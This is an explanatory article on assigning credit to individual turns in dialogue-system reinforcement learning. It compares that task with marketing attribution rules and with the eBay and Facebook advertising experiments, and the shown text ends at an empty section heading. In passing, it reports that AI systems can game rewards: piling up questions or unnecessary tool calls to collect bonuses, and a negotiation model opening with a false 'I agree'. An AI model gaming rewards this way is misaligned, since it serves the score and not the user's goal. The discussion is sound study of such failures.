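# Assigning credit to individual turns from the outcome of a whole conversation, with lessons from marketing attribution

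## One outcome, many turns: the problem and its terms

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve the reward or blame for a later result. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem back to 1961 and describes it as estimating, from limited experience, how much influence an action has over an outcome. The problem arises in chatbots and other dialogue systems whenever the only feedback is a single result for a whole conversation. Advertisers call a version of it attribution. When a customer sees several ads and buys once, the advertiser has to decide how much each ad contributed.

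### A five-star conversation

A customer writes to an internet provider that the connection has been down since morning. The provider's dialogue system sends five messages. It greets the customer, then asks what colour the router light is, and the customer says orange. It suggests swapping the cable, which takes the customer ten minutes and changes nothing. It then suggests a factory reset, and the connection comes back. Finally, it asks, "did that help?" The customer says yes and gives five stars.

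The transcript and the rating don't show which turn, if any, led to the five stars. A turn here is one message by the system, together with the conversation it replies to. The outcome is the single result for the whole conversation, in this case the rating. The reset is the obvious candidate, but the system might never have got to it without the question about the light. The cable swap wasted ten minutes and probably some goodwill, though it did rule out one possible cause. The closing question repaired nothing, but it was the last thing the customer read before choosing a rating. The provider might also have had an outage that happened to end during the reset, in which case no turn deserves credit.

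Google's help page *About attribution models* gives a similar example from advertising. A customer searches four times, starting with "restaurant tuscany" and ending with "3 star restaurant abigaille florence". Each time she clicks an ad for the same restaurant, and after the fourth click she books a table. Each click is a touchpoint, a contact between customer and advertiser. The booking is the conversion, the event the advertiser wants. Most advertisers are used to giving the last click all the credit. But her last search already contained the restaurant's name, so she had presumably chosen it before that click. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017) points out that no data show how the credit should have been divided, so an advertiser can't simply check a rule for dividing it against the right answer.

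The terms of the two fields line up like this:

| Advertising | Dialogue training |
|---|---|
| Touchpoint | Turn |
| Customer journey | Conversation |
| Conversion | Outcome |
| Attribution | Credit assignment |
| Change to the budget | Training update |

The last row is why anyone cares about the others. Purchases often come long after the ads, and *Multi-Touch Attribution Based Budget Allocation in Online Advertising* (2015) ties the two problems together: an advertiser can't divide money among campaigns sensibly without a view of how many purchases each one produced. Wang and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation. For each advertising channel *i*, take the value of the conversions credited to it and divide by what it cost:

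R_i = (value credited to channel i) / (cost of channel i)

The advertiser then chooses budgets B_i to maximize the sum of R_i × B_i, within a total budget and a cap for each channel. Because that sum is linear, the best plan fills the channel with the highest R_i to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the money runs out. A small error in credit can therefore have a large effect on the budgets if it swaps two channels in the ranking. When an advertiser uses Google's automated bidding, the choice of attribution model changes the bids without anyone adjusting them.

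### How credit turns into behaviour

In dialogue training, credit changes what the system is likely to write next time. The system's policy is its rule for choosing the next message given the conversation so far. For a language model the policy amounts to a probability for every possible message. The return is the total reward over the conversation. When the rating is the only reward, the return of the support conversation is just 5. (Many methods also discount later rewards, which the example ignores.)

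OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a guide to one of the basic training methods, explains that the method raises the probability of actions that led to higher return and lowers the probability of those that led to lower return. For each message the system sent, the training program computes the small change to the model's parameters that would make that message more likely. It multiplies each change by a number called the message's credit, then adds up the results. Messages with positive credit become more likely in similar conversations, and those with negative credit become less likely.

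The raw rating would be a poor choice for that number. Ratings run from one to five, so even a one-star conversation would give all its messages a push upwards, only a weaker one. What matters is whether a message did better than could be expected at that point, and the name for this quantity is the advantage. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the same introduction to reinforcement learning, defines it as

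A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the situation (the conversation so far) and *a* is the action (the next message). V(s) is the expected return if the policy carries on from *s* as usual. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system sends message *a* and the policy carries on as usual after that. With invented numbers, the support conversation might look like this:

| Turn | Expected rating before it (V) | Expected rating once sent (Q) | Advantage |
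|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 3.6 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| Wrong suggestion | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| Right suggestion | 3.4 | 4.3 | +0.9 |
| Closing question | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |

The expected rating also changes between the rows, because the customer replies. For instance, it falls from 3.7 to 3.4 when the customer reports that the new cable made no difference.

This table would solve credit assignment, but trainers don't have it. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works without it. Trainers run several conversations from the same starting point, usually with a language model playing the customer, and each conversation gets one score at the end. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), for example, the simulated customer grades the conversation on whether the problem was solved and on the customer's final mood. GRPO then subtracts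 the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four conversations score 5, 3, 2 and 2. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the best conversation gets (5 − 3) / 1.22, or about +1.63. Every word the system wrote in that conversation gets +1.63, including the advice to swap the cable.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, object that a useful question, an error and the later repair all get the same advantage. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotionally difficult conversations, makes the same complaint about replies that calm a user and replies that upset one.

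Over thousands of conversations, the flat rule will on average push bad suggestions down, because they will turn up more often in the badly rated conversations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls the rule a crude approximation that still works when the sequence is short. The problem grows with length, and systems that use tools now often run for 10 to 100 turns or more, so one mistake on turn three can lower the credit for dozens of good decisions after it.

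Zhao and colleagues tested whether finer credit helps by keeping the flat advantage and adding a second term based on the customer's next reply. If the customer supplies the information requested, the preceding stretch of system messages counts as progress; if the customer disputes a suggestion, it counts as friction. In the running example, the answer "orange" would count in favor of the clarifying question, and a complaint about the cable would count against the swap. With the rest of the training unchanged, the average success rate on nine sets of customer-service tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. Most of the gain came from telecom tasks, and the larger model did worse on two of the retail sets.

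### Sharing credit and measuring effect

People who ask "how much credit does this turn deserve?" may want either of two quantities, which can easily differ. One is the turn's share of the outcome, where the shares of all the turns add up to the whole. The other is the turn's incremental effect, which is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it.

Suppose the repair needed both the clarifying question and the reset, so the customer would have given two stars if the system had left out either one. Each then has an incremental effect of three stars, for a total of six, but together they added only three. Or suppose the system made two suggestions, either of which would have restored the connection. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an incremental effect of zero, although the customer would still be offline if the system had made neither.

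The invented table has the same property. Its advantages add up to 0.9, although the rating was 1.4 above the 3.6 expected at the start. The other 0.5 comes from the customer's replies turning out better, on balance, than expected. Advantages aren't shares of the outcome, so they can be correct without adding up to the full 1.4.

Attribution in advertising has mostly meant dividing credit among ads. *Shapley Meets Uniform*, a paper on the theory of attribution, defines the task as assessing what each advertiser action contributes to the eventual conversion. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Making Sense of Attribution in Online Advertising*, one of the paper's co-authors compares last-click credit to giving a footballer who scores all the glory and ignoring the final pass. That comparison is about dividing credit unfairly, but another example in the article shows a more serious problem. Someone who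 already wants a product searches for it, clicks a paid link and buys it, but might well have clicked the free search result just below if the paid link hadn't been there. Sharing the credit among more ads doesn't help here, because the sale might have happened without any of them.

The choice between the two directly affects spending. Wang and colleagues contrast two ways of bidding for the chance to show someone an ad. In the first, the advertiser bids the value of a sale times the probability that the person buys. In the second, the advertiser bids the value of a sale times the *increase* in that probability due to the ad. Suppose a sale is worth $100, and Anna will buy with probability 10% if she sees the ad and 9% if she doesn't, while for Ben the probabilities are 3% and 1%. The advertiser would bid $10 for Anna and $3 for Ben under the first method, but $1 for Anna and $2 for Ben under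 the second. If the aim is more sales, the second method is right, because the ad raises Ben's chance of buying by more than Anna's, even though Anna is much more likely to buy.

Zhang argues that the effect of an action has no definite size until someone states what would have replaced it and how things would have continued afterwards. The effect of a message is then the difference in average outcome between two copies of the same situation, one where the actual message is sent and one where the replacement is, with both continuing under the same rules. The advantage is a special case, in which the replacement is whatever message the policy would typically send. If the system greets every customer with the same words, its greeting therefore has an advantage of exactly zero, even if half the customers would leave without one. The advantage is the right number for adjusting a policy, but it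 doesn't measure whether greetings are worth having.

Records of past conversations may not be enough to find these effects, however many records we have. Zhang has a small proof of this that fits the support example. Suppose the system recommends a reset when a certain flag is set on the account and a cable swap when it isn't. The flag is set for half the customers but doesn't appear in the transcripts, and everyone ends up satisfied. Perhaps resets work for everybody and cable swaps only for the customers who got them, or perhaps it is the other way round. The transcripts would be identical either way, so no analysis of them could determine even which suggestion is better.

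### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

In advertising, credit determines how much rival firms are paid. A search engine, a news site and a discount-code site may all have contributed to one sale, but the seller has only one sale's worth of commission to pay out, so their shares have to add up to that amount. The firms also have reason to seek credit whether or not they bring in sales, and some of them do. Even an honest firm can lose credit to its rivals. Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which bidding on the increase in probability brought the advertiser more conversions, but the last-touch rule credited more conversions to the competing bidders who used the other method.

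In a conversation, by contrast, a single policy writes all five turns. Pignatelli and colleagues treat one agent's decisions over time as a separate problem from working out which of several agents was responsible. The clarifying question isn't paid for its credit, and the reset loses nothing if the question gets more. The main concern is therefore whether the update moves the policy in a good direction. Whether credit is divided fairly between turns, or adds up to the whole outcome, matters very little. A version of the incentive problem remains, because an update makes any kind of message that receives credit more common. If a rule gives closing questions too much credit, the system will ask more of them, even if nobody is trying to exploit the rule.

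The other difference is that a turn usually can't be removed without changing the rest of the conversation. An advertiser can withhold one ad from a random group of customers and leave everything else alone. Ads aren't fully independent of one another (the diner in Florence typed the restaurant's name on her fourth search, quite possibly because of the earlier clicks), but the experiment still makes sense. If the question about the light is deleted from a conversation, the customer has no reason to give the answer about the light, and the later turns reply to something that nobody wrote. The system has to send a different message, the customer has to react to it, and the rest of the conversation has to happen again.

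The number of conversations needed grows quickly. Trying four possible messages at each of five turns takes 4⁵, or 1,024, conversations. *MICA* (2026), which studies emotional support dialogues, rejects full comparison because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue. Full comparison also requires simulated customers, because nobody can return a real one to the moment before the cable swap. Zhang warns that even in simulation, feeding the same text back into the model doesn't restore everything else that had changed by then, such as the state of the router.

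## Fixed rules for sharing credit

Since nobody can compare every possible version of a customer's journey, advertisers have mostly divided credit by fixed rules. A fixed rule looks at a touchpoint's place in the sequence, or at how long before the purchase it came, and ignores everything else about it. Google's help page for Campaign Manager 360, the company's system for delivering and tracking ads, covers the five best-known rules:

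- Last click (or last touch) gives all the credit to the final touchpoint.
- First click gives all of it to the first one.
- Linear gives every touchpoint the same share.
- Time decay halves a touchpoint's credit for every seven days between it and the purchase.
- Position-based gives 40% to the first touchpoint, 40% to the last, and splits the other 20% among those in between.

The page's example is a customer who clicks an interactive ad, then a search ad a week later, then a link in an email the same day. A few hours after that, she sees a banner while booking a holiday, goes straight to the shop's site and buys. The linear rule gives each of the four 25%, and the position-based rule gives them 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. Which of the four came last depends on whether seeing an ad counts, because the email got the last click but she saw the banner later.

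### Five rules, one conversation

Here are the same rules applied to the five-star support conversation, next to the invented advantages from earlier:

| Turn | Last click | First click | Linear | Time decay | Position-based | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1/31 (0.03) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2/31 (0.06) | 0.067 | +0.4 |
| Wrong suggestion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4/31 (0.13) | 0.067 | −0.4 |
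| Right suggestion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 8/31 (0.26) | 0.067 | +0.9 |
| Closing question | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 16/31 (0.52) | 0.4 | 0 |

In the time-decay column, each turn gets twice the credit of the one before it. Google's seven-day half-life would be useless here because, in a half-hour conversation, the greeting would get 99.8% as much credit as the closing question, which is almost the same as the linear rule's equal split.

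None of the rules assigns credit close to the advantages. Last click and first click each give all the credit to a turn that changed nothing, and the position-based rule gives 80% to those two turns together. No rule can give negative credit, so the advice to swap the cable gets zero or a positive share. Time decay gives the reset twice as much as the cable swap, but only because the reset came later. If the system had suggested the reset first, and then the cable while the router was still restarting, the cable would have got 8/31 and the reset 4/31. This is position bias, where credit depends on an action's place in the sequence and not on what the action changed.

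Adding a message shows the same thing. Suppose the system finishes with "anything else I can help with?", which doesn't change the repair. Last click moves all the credit to the new message. The position-based rule cuts the credit for "did that help?" from 0.4 to 0.05. Time decay gives the new message 32/63, just over half, and cuts the reset's share from 26% to 13%.

The position-based rule also gives each middle touchpoint less credit as the journey gets longer. Rijo (2026) points out in *Position-based attribution* that a middle touchpoint in a ten-step journey gets 2.5%, however much it mattered. Journeys with only one or two touchpoints need separate rules. The software company Adobe, for instance, gives a lone touchpoint 100% and splits the credit evenly between two. Adobe also offers a "J curve" with 60% on the last touchpoint and 20% on the first, an "inverse J" with those weights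 swapped, and a version in which users set their own weights.

People have argued about these rules mostly from common sense, because there is no correct answer to check them against. In *Multi-Channel Attribution Modeling*, a widely quoted blog post, Kaushik (2013) compares first-click credit to crediting a first girlfriend for a later marriage, and linear credit to giving every child in a competition a certificate. Kaushik prefers time decay, arguing that each earlier touchpoint had its chance to make the sale and missed it (if they "were magnificent, why did they not convert?"). That seems wrong for any touchpoint whose job is to prepare for a later one, as the question about the router light prepared for the reset.

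Rijo also reports a reply from the consultant Brian Clifton, who defended the 40/20/40 split for companies with weak brands, arguing that the first contact matters more for them. That could well be true, but the rule's output can't show whether it is, since the 40% was an input. Kaushik appeals to better evidence at one point. His custom model gives the last channel a good share because, in his own experiments, removing it had a material impact on conversions. He gives no figures, but removing a channel and watching what happens is at least a test of its effect.

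### How last click became the default

Last click was the easiest rule to compute. Early analytics tools could identify the link that led to the visit in which a customer bought, but according to Kaushik they lacked the computing power to connect that visit to the customer's earlier ones. The first touchpoint is harder to find even now. Tools usually recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, and people delete cookies or switch devices. *Digital Attribution Primer 2.0* (2016), a guide from the trade body IAB, warns that this can hide the true first event. It says last touch was popular because it was simple and because people believed no legitimate alternative existed.

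Buckingham-Jones (2021), in *Who invented the last click attribution horror?*, traces the spread of last-click attribution to the IAB's guidelines for counting clicks and to Google's 2005 purchase of Urchin, the start-up whose product became Google Analytics. Greg Stuart, a former head of the IAB, calls writing the guidelines "a big mistake" because they made clicks seem a more valid measure than they were. He also blames lazy agencies. The standard reports in Google's older Analytics product used a variant that ignored visits where the customer had come directly to the site and credited the last channel before that. *Multi-Touch Attribution Based Budget Allocation in Online Advertising*, written at an advertising technology firm, calls last touch the most commonly used method.

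So the reasons for the default were mostly about data and convenience, and none of them shows that the last click causes the sale.

### Google drops four of the rules

By 2016 advertisers could choose among the rules in Google's main ad-buying product. The first big change came when Srinivasan (2021), in *The future of attribution is data-driven*, announced that data-driven attribution would be the new default in Google Ads. This method estimates each touchpoint's contribution from past customer journeys instead of fixing it in advance. Advertisers could still switch back to any of the five rules.

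Google retired four of the five rules two years later. *First click, linear, time decay, and position-based attribution models are going away* (Rasson, 2023) announced the change on 6 April 2023. From June, advertisers could no longer newly select those four rules, and from September Google moved the remaining users to data-driven attribution unless they chose last click. Rasson's main reasons are that predefined rules can't adapt to changing customer journeys and that fewer than 3% of web conversions in Google Ads still used the four.

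Neither reason is much evidence about accuracy. Low use was partly to be expected, because Google had already made something else the default. Last click is as predefined as the other four, yet Google kept it. Rasson says that data-driven attribution improves performance when combined with automated bidding, but gives no figures.

The retirement also covered only Google Ads and Google Analytics 4. As of October 2026, three of Google's products for large advertisers still offer the position-based rule, according to Rijo, and Google's *Types of basic attribution models* lists last click as the default in one of them, Search Ads 360.

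### A discount on early words

Dialogue researchers have used something very like time decay. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a system at Facebook to negotiate. Two parties chat about how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each knows only what the items are worth to itself, and both score zero if they end up reporting different deals. The model first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then bargained with a frozen copy of itself and learned from its scores, with this credit for each word it wrote:

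credit = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the final score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's place in it. The discount factor γ was 0.95, so a word's weight halved every 13 or 14 words, or a little under two typical messages.

With a factor of 0.9 per turn over ten turns, the first turn gets 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, of the last turn's weight. A factor of 0.5 would give the 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 pattern of the time-decay column. Unlike the marketing rule, this one can assign blame. After a worse-than-average deal, r − μ is negative, and the late words get most of the blame.

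Discounting is reasonable because less happens between a late turn and the result, so the link between them is less noisy. But it also changes what the training optimizes. At 0.9 per turn, a five-star ending three turns away is worth 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6, so the training favors a four-star ending now. The provider may want this if customers hate long chats, but it should choose that goal deliberately. In the formula above, a bad deal counts as a negative number, so discounting also shrinks the penalty when the deal comes later. The training therefore rewards closing good deals quickly and dragging out bad ones.

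It is hard to tell how much any of this mattered in practice. The trained model beat the frozen imitator 7.1 points to 4.2. But against people it averaged 4.3, below the imitator's 4.7, largely because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal (67% compared with 77%). Lewis and colleagues attribute this to aggressive bargaining, since people walked away from a stubborn opponent more readily than the simulated partner did.

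They also noticed that the version that simulated possible continuations before each message tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed people. They suggest that such messages usually came near the end of the human dialogues and rarely drew further bargaining, so the model had learned that they help an offer go through. If so, this position bias came from the data rather than the credit rule.

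### Full credit for every turn

GRPO's flat rule gives every turn the same credit regardless of position, and *AgentOPSD* (November 2026) still describes it as the standard version. The linear rule also treats turns equally, but it divides the advantage among them, while GRPO gives each turn the full amount. With the earlier advantage of +1.63 and five turns, each turn would get about 0.33 under the linear rule and 1.63 under GRPO.

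The more important difference appears across many conversations. Suppose the support system handles 1,000 customers, always with the same greeting and in five messages. It flips a coin to decide whether to suggest a reset or a new cable. The reset works for 400 of 500 customers and the cable for 200 of 500, for an overall success rate of 0.6. A marketing-style report gives each message 0.2 of every success. Training gives each message the result minus the average, which is +0.4 for a success and −0.6 for a failure.

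| Message | Linear report | Training with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 600 × 0.2 = 120 | 600 × 0.4 − 400 × 0.6 = 0 |
| Reset | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 400 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.6 = +100 |
| Cable | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.6 = −100 |

The linear report ranks the greeting first, and would still do so with data from a million more customers. In training, the greeting's good and bad results cancel out, and the reset and the cable receive different amounts of credit.

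Counting the failures is part of the reason, but random choice matters too. Even a marketing report that included the failures could credit an ad that did nothing, because advertisers aim ads at people who already look likely to buy, so buyers may have seen more of it. Measuring the ad's effect takes an experiment, such as eBay's test of switching off search ads. A dialogue system in training runs a small experiment at every turn, because it draws its message at random from the policy's probabilities. Two customers with identical conversations so far can therefore get different messages by chance.

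The general argument is short. Let g be the parameter change that makes the chosen message more likely. The probabilities of all possible messages must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the average of g over the policy's own choices is zero:

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability of message *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ means the change with respect to the model's parameters. Any part of the credit that would have been the same whatever message the system sent therefore drops out of the average update. With R for the return and b for a fixed baseline, such as the expected rating at the start:

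E[g × (R − b)] = E[g × (Q(s, a) − b)] = E[g × A(s, a)]

So giving every turn the whole result moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as giving each turn its true advantage, which makes the estimate unbiased. The argument holds only if the current policy produced the conversations (that is, they are "on-policy") and the whole return is used.

### Where the noise comes from

Some recent papers seem to contradict this. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO becomes more biased over many turns because it subtracts the result expected at the start of the conversation rather than the result expected at the current turn. *RTPO* (2026) likewise concludes that a whole-conversation advantage isn't a valid signal for one turn, since it also depends on the state before that turn and on luck afterward.

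They are right about the credit of an individual turn. In the invented support table the expected rating at the start was 3.6, so a turn's average credit under the flat rule is Q − 3.6:

| Turn | Advantage | Average flat credit |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong suggestion | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Right suggestion | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Closing question | 0 | +1.1 |

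The last column is a terrible guide to which turns helped, because the credit it gives each turn is biased, but the average update is unbiased. The column ranks the closing question first, yet any closing message would have averaged about +1.1 at that point because the connection was already back. The pushes toward different closing messages therefore cancel out on average. The column also gives the cable swap +0.1, but the policy's usual messages at that point average +0.5, so the swap becomes less likely relative to them.

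In practice, GRPO departs from this ideal. Its standard objective, which *PBSD* (2026) writes out in full, divides each conversation's total push by its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), which partly restores the linear rule. At equal advantage, a token in a conversation twice as long gets half the push, so the method rewards short successes more strongly per token and punishes long failures less. The objective also clips large updates. The exact result above holds for the plain method, without these changes.

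Even the plain method can be very slow. If a new wording of the closing question raises the success rate by one percentage point above the average of 60%, it takes roughly 10,000 conversations with that wording before the effect is twice the size of the noise, because single results vary with a standard deviation of about 49 points. Meanwhile, every other turn also gets pushes from results it had no part in, and a longer conversation has more of these pushes to cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training for systems that search and write reports, describes the single advantage as simple and robust but slow to credit early steps that mattered.

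### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

An obvious remedy is to add rewards along the way, such as half a star whenever the customer answers a clarifying question. The danger is equally obvious: a system could ask twenty questions and collect ten stars. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The trainer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every situation a number. Moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* then earns the extra reward

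F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Set γ to 1 and the potential at the end of the conversation to 0. When the extra rewards are added up, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only −Φ(start) remains. Every conversation from the same start gets the same total adjustment, whatever the system wrote, so the best policy stays the best. (With a discount the sum works out the same way.)

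The expected rating V is a natural choice of potential. In the support conversation it was 3.6 before the greeting, then 3.6, 4.1, 3.4 and 4.7 before the later turns. The extra rewards for the first four turns are therefore 0, +0.5, −0.7 and +1.3. The closing turn gets the five-star rating plus an extra reward of −4.7, for a total of +0.3. The five turns' totals add up to 1.4, which is the rating minus the 3.6 expected at the start. A pointless second question about the light would leave the expected rating unchanged and get no extra reward.

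This helps only if the trainer stops giving the total to every turn. Otherwise each turn gets 1.4, which is the flat rule again. If each turn instead gets the sum of the rewards from that point on, the closing question's credit drops to 0.3, while the reset gets 1.6. The trainer also needs a decent estimate of the expected rating, usually from a second learned model called a critic. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

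Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any extra reward that can't be written in this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. Many rewards in current use lack the guarantee. Li and colleagues describe one method that gives a small bonus whenever the system makes a well-formed tool call that runs successfully. The method never subtracts the bonus later, so the system can gain reward by making unnecessary calls. The survey finds that rewards for individual steps help, but that dense ones can lead systems to game the reward or avoid tools altogether. It describes training that puts the final outcome first as more stable.

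## eBay's test of search advertising

None of the rules for dividing credit can show whether a sale would have happened without the ads. In 2012 eBay tested this by switching off its search ads. A search ad is a link that a search engine shows near its free results, and the advertiser pays each time someone clicks it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports the results.

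### Searches for eBay itself

People who search for "ebay shoes" presumably want to go to eBay, and a free link to the site usually sits just below the ad. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on searches containing its own name on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines, but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's engine to eBay then fell by 5.6%. After Blake and colleagues used eBay's traffic from the other search engines to correct for the season, the loss was only 0.5%.

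The paper reports that free results captured 99.5% of the forgone clicks, but according to a footnote, the remaining 0.5% is a share of all clicks, paid and free. That equals about 1.5% of the paid clicks, so free links replaced roughly 98.5% of those. The estimate is also fairly noisy, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the data would also fit a loss of 4% of all clicks, or about an eighth of the paid ones. In a later test, eBay stopped the same ads in 8 of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on sales, although 16 states are too few for a precise estimate.

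Some marketers defend these ads as protection against rivals who would otherwise bid on the company's name. Blake and colleagues did not see rivals do this after eBay stopped buying the ads.

### Every other search ad

Searches like "used gibson les paul" are a harder case, because the searcher may not know that eBay sells old guitars. eBay was bidding on more than 100 million such phrases. Google let advertisers set bids by region, so the researchers drew 133 of the 210 US market regions at random and divided them into groups of 68 and 65 with similar sales histories. A coin flip decided which group would stop getting the ads. eBay then turned off the ads for 60 days in the 68 regions, which had about 30% of its US traffic.

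By eBay's usual count this looked like a disaster. eBay credited a sale to a search ad if the customer bought within 24 hours of clicking one, and credited sales in the 68 regions fell by more than 72%. (They didn't reach zero because Google and eBay sometimes placed a customer in the wrong region.) But total sales hardly moved. The researchers estimated

ln(sales in region i on day t) = β × (ads on) + γ_i + δ_t + noise

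where γ_i is the region's usual level and δ_t covers whatever happened everywhere that day. The ads' effect β came out at 0.0066, or 0.66% of sales, with a standard error of 0.55 points, so it could easily be zero.

To turn this into a return on investment, they used

ROI ≈ β / (1 + β) × (revenue / ad spending) − 1

With revenue of $2,881 million and spending of $51 million, each dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents. Two ordinary regressions on data from before the test gave very different answers:

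| Method | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on ad spending | 4,173% |
| The same, with controls for region and day | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%) |

(The paper's introduction gives the second figure as "over 1,400%".) The first regression mostly reflects that big regions have more spending and more sales. The controls deal with that, but eBay pays per click, so its customers partly decide what it spends. If many people in Chicago feel like shopping one Tuesday, they search more, click more ads and buy more. Spending and sales then rise together even if the ads change nobody's mind. Separate controls for Chicago and for that Tuesday can't remove a change that happened only in Chicago on that day.

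The −63% is less certain than the experimental result behind it, because eBay wouldn't publish its own accounts and the revenue and spending figures come from public sources. The ads needed to raise sales by about 1.8% to break even, and the interval only just excludes that. If eBay spent half as much as the public figure, the central estimate would be −26% and the interval would include a healthy profit, though one far below 1,632%. These are also short-term returns for a very well-known company, and Blake and colleagues accept that small or new firms might do better.

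### Who bought because of the ads

The ads did raise sales to new users and to people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. Blake and colleagues found no significant effect on customers who had bought at least three.

Yet regular customers accounted for most of the credited sales and most of the ad spending. Even people who bought more than 50 items a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking a paid ad. An advertiser that allocated its budget by credited sales would therefore have moved money toward regular customers and away from the only customers the ads influenced.

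Measuring the ads' effect on clicks would also have been misleading. When the non-brand ads stopped, eBay lost about 58 clicks overall for every 100 paid clicks that disappeared, so most of the paid clicks were ones it would not otherwise have received. Researchers at Google had reported a higher share, 89%, across their own studies. But the extra clicks brought hardly any extra sales. One reason may be that a shopper can go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in one sitting. Someone training a dialogue system could make the same mistake by judging a message by whether it gets more replies, when the goal is to solve the user's problem.

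### Meeting people who are about to buy

The gap between credit and effect has a simple form. Compare how often people buy after clicking an ad with how often everyone else buys:

difference = effect of the ad on those who clicked + (how often they would have bought anyway − how often everyone else buys)

The part in brackets is selection. A search ad appears when someone is already looking for the product, so this part can be large even when the ad's effect is zero. It tends to be largest for the touchpoints nearest the purchase, which get the credit under last-click attribution. This would be true even if every publisher were honest, but some firms paid by the last touch have exploited it deliberately.

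Measuring the effect of ads that appear without a search has a related problem, which Lewis, Rao and Reiley named activity bias in *Here, There, and Everywhere* (2011). People who spend a lot of time online on a given day see more ads that day and also do more of everything else. In one of their experiments, an ad raised searches related to the brand by 5.4%, while regressions that didn't use the experiment estimated an increase of between 871% and 1,198%. In another, many more people opened an account with the advertiser's competitor on the day they saw the ad than on other days, but the ad caused hardly any of that increase.

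It takes very little selection to ruin an estimate. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, describe a typical retailer whose customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. A good campaign costs 14 cents per person and raises sales by 35 cents, for a return of 25%. The share of the variation in spending that the campaign explains is then

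R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² = 0.0000054

Suppose that people who see the ad differ in some hidden way that explains 0.01% of the variation in spending. By the same formula, this difference corresponds to a $1.50 gap, more than four times the true effect. No analyst would notice a variable that weak. Even a clean experiment needs about two million people to detect the 35-cent effect reliably, and with 200,000 it would miss it about three times in four.

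### Five thousand facts about each user

Analysts might hope to replace the experiment with richer data. If they knew enough about each person, they could compare people who saw the ad with people who did not see it but were otherwise just as likely to buy.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tested this on 663 large experiments at Facebook. Each was a holdout test, in which Facebook randomly assigns everyone in the target audience to a test or control group. When the ad wins the auction for a slot in front of someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead, so the control group sees what it would have seen without the campaign. In the typical experiment, about 77% of the test group saw the ad, so analysts divide the difference between the groups by that share to get the effect on people who saw it.

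To imitate an advertiser with no experiment, the researchers set the control group aside. They compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, using more than 5,000 features to adjust for the differences. These included age, interests, recent activity, earlier conversions and even Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to convert. One method grouped people by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compared them within groups. The other, double machine learning, also predicted each person's outcome, and did better overall. These are its errors, where lift means the extra conversions as a percentage of those expected without the ad:

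| Outcome | Median true lift | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 19% | 107 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 6% | 62 points |

A typical campaign raised purchases and other final steps by 6%, and the typical estimate was wrong by ten times that. In an earlier version of the paper, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), adjusting with double machine learning still did better than a raw comparison in about four cases out of five. Both methods did worst on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, where customers who would have bought anyway are most common.

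Gordon and colleagues think the problem is the data more than the models. Facebook had thousands of facts about each user but kept no full record of each auction, including all the factors that determined which ad won. They mention a method by Tunuguntla (2021) that used detailed bidding data and came close to an experimental result. If they are right, a record of how an ad came to be shown matters more than another thousand facts about the user. Dialogue trainers can keep a similar record by storing the probability that the policy gave to each message when it sent it.

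### Using experiments to correct the credit

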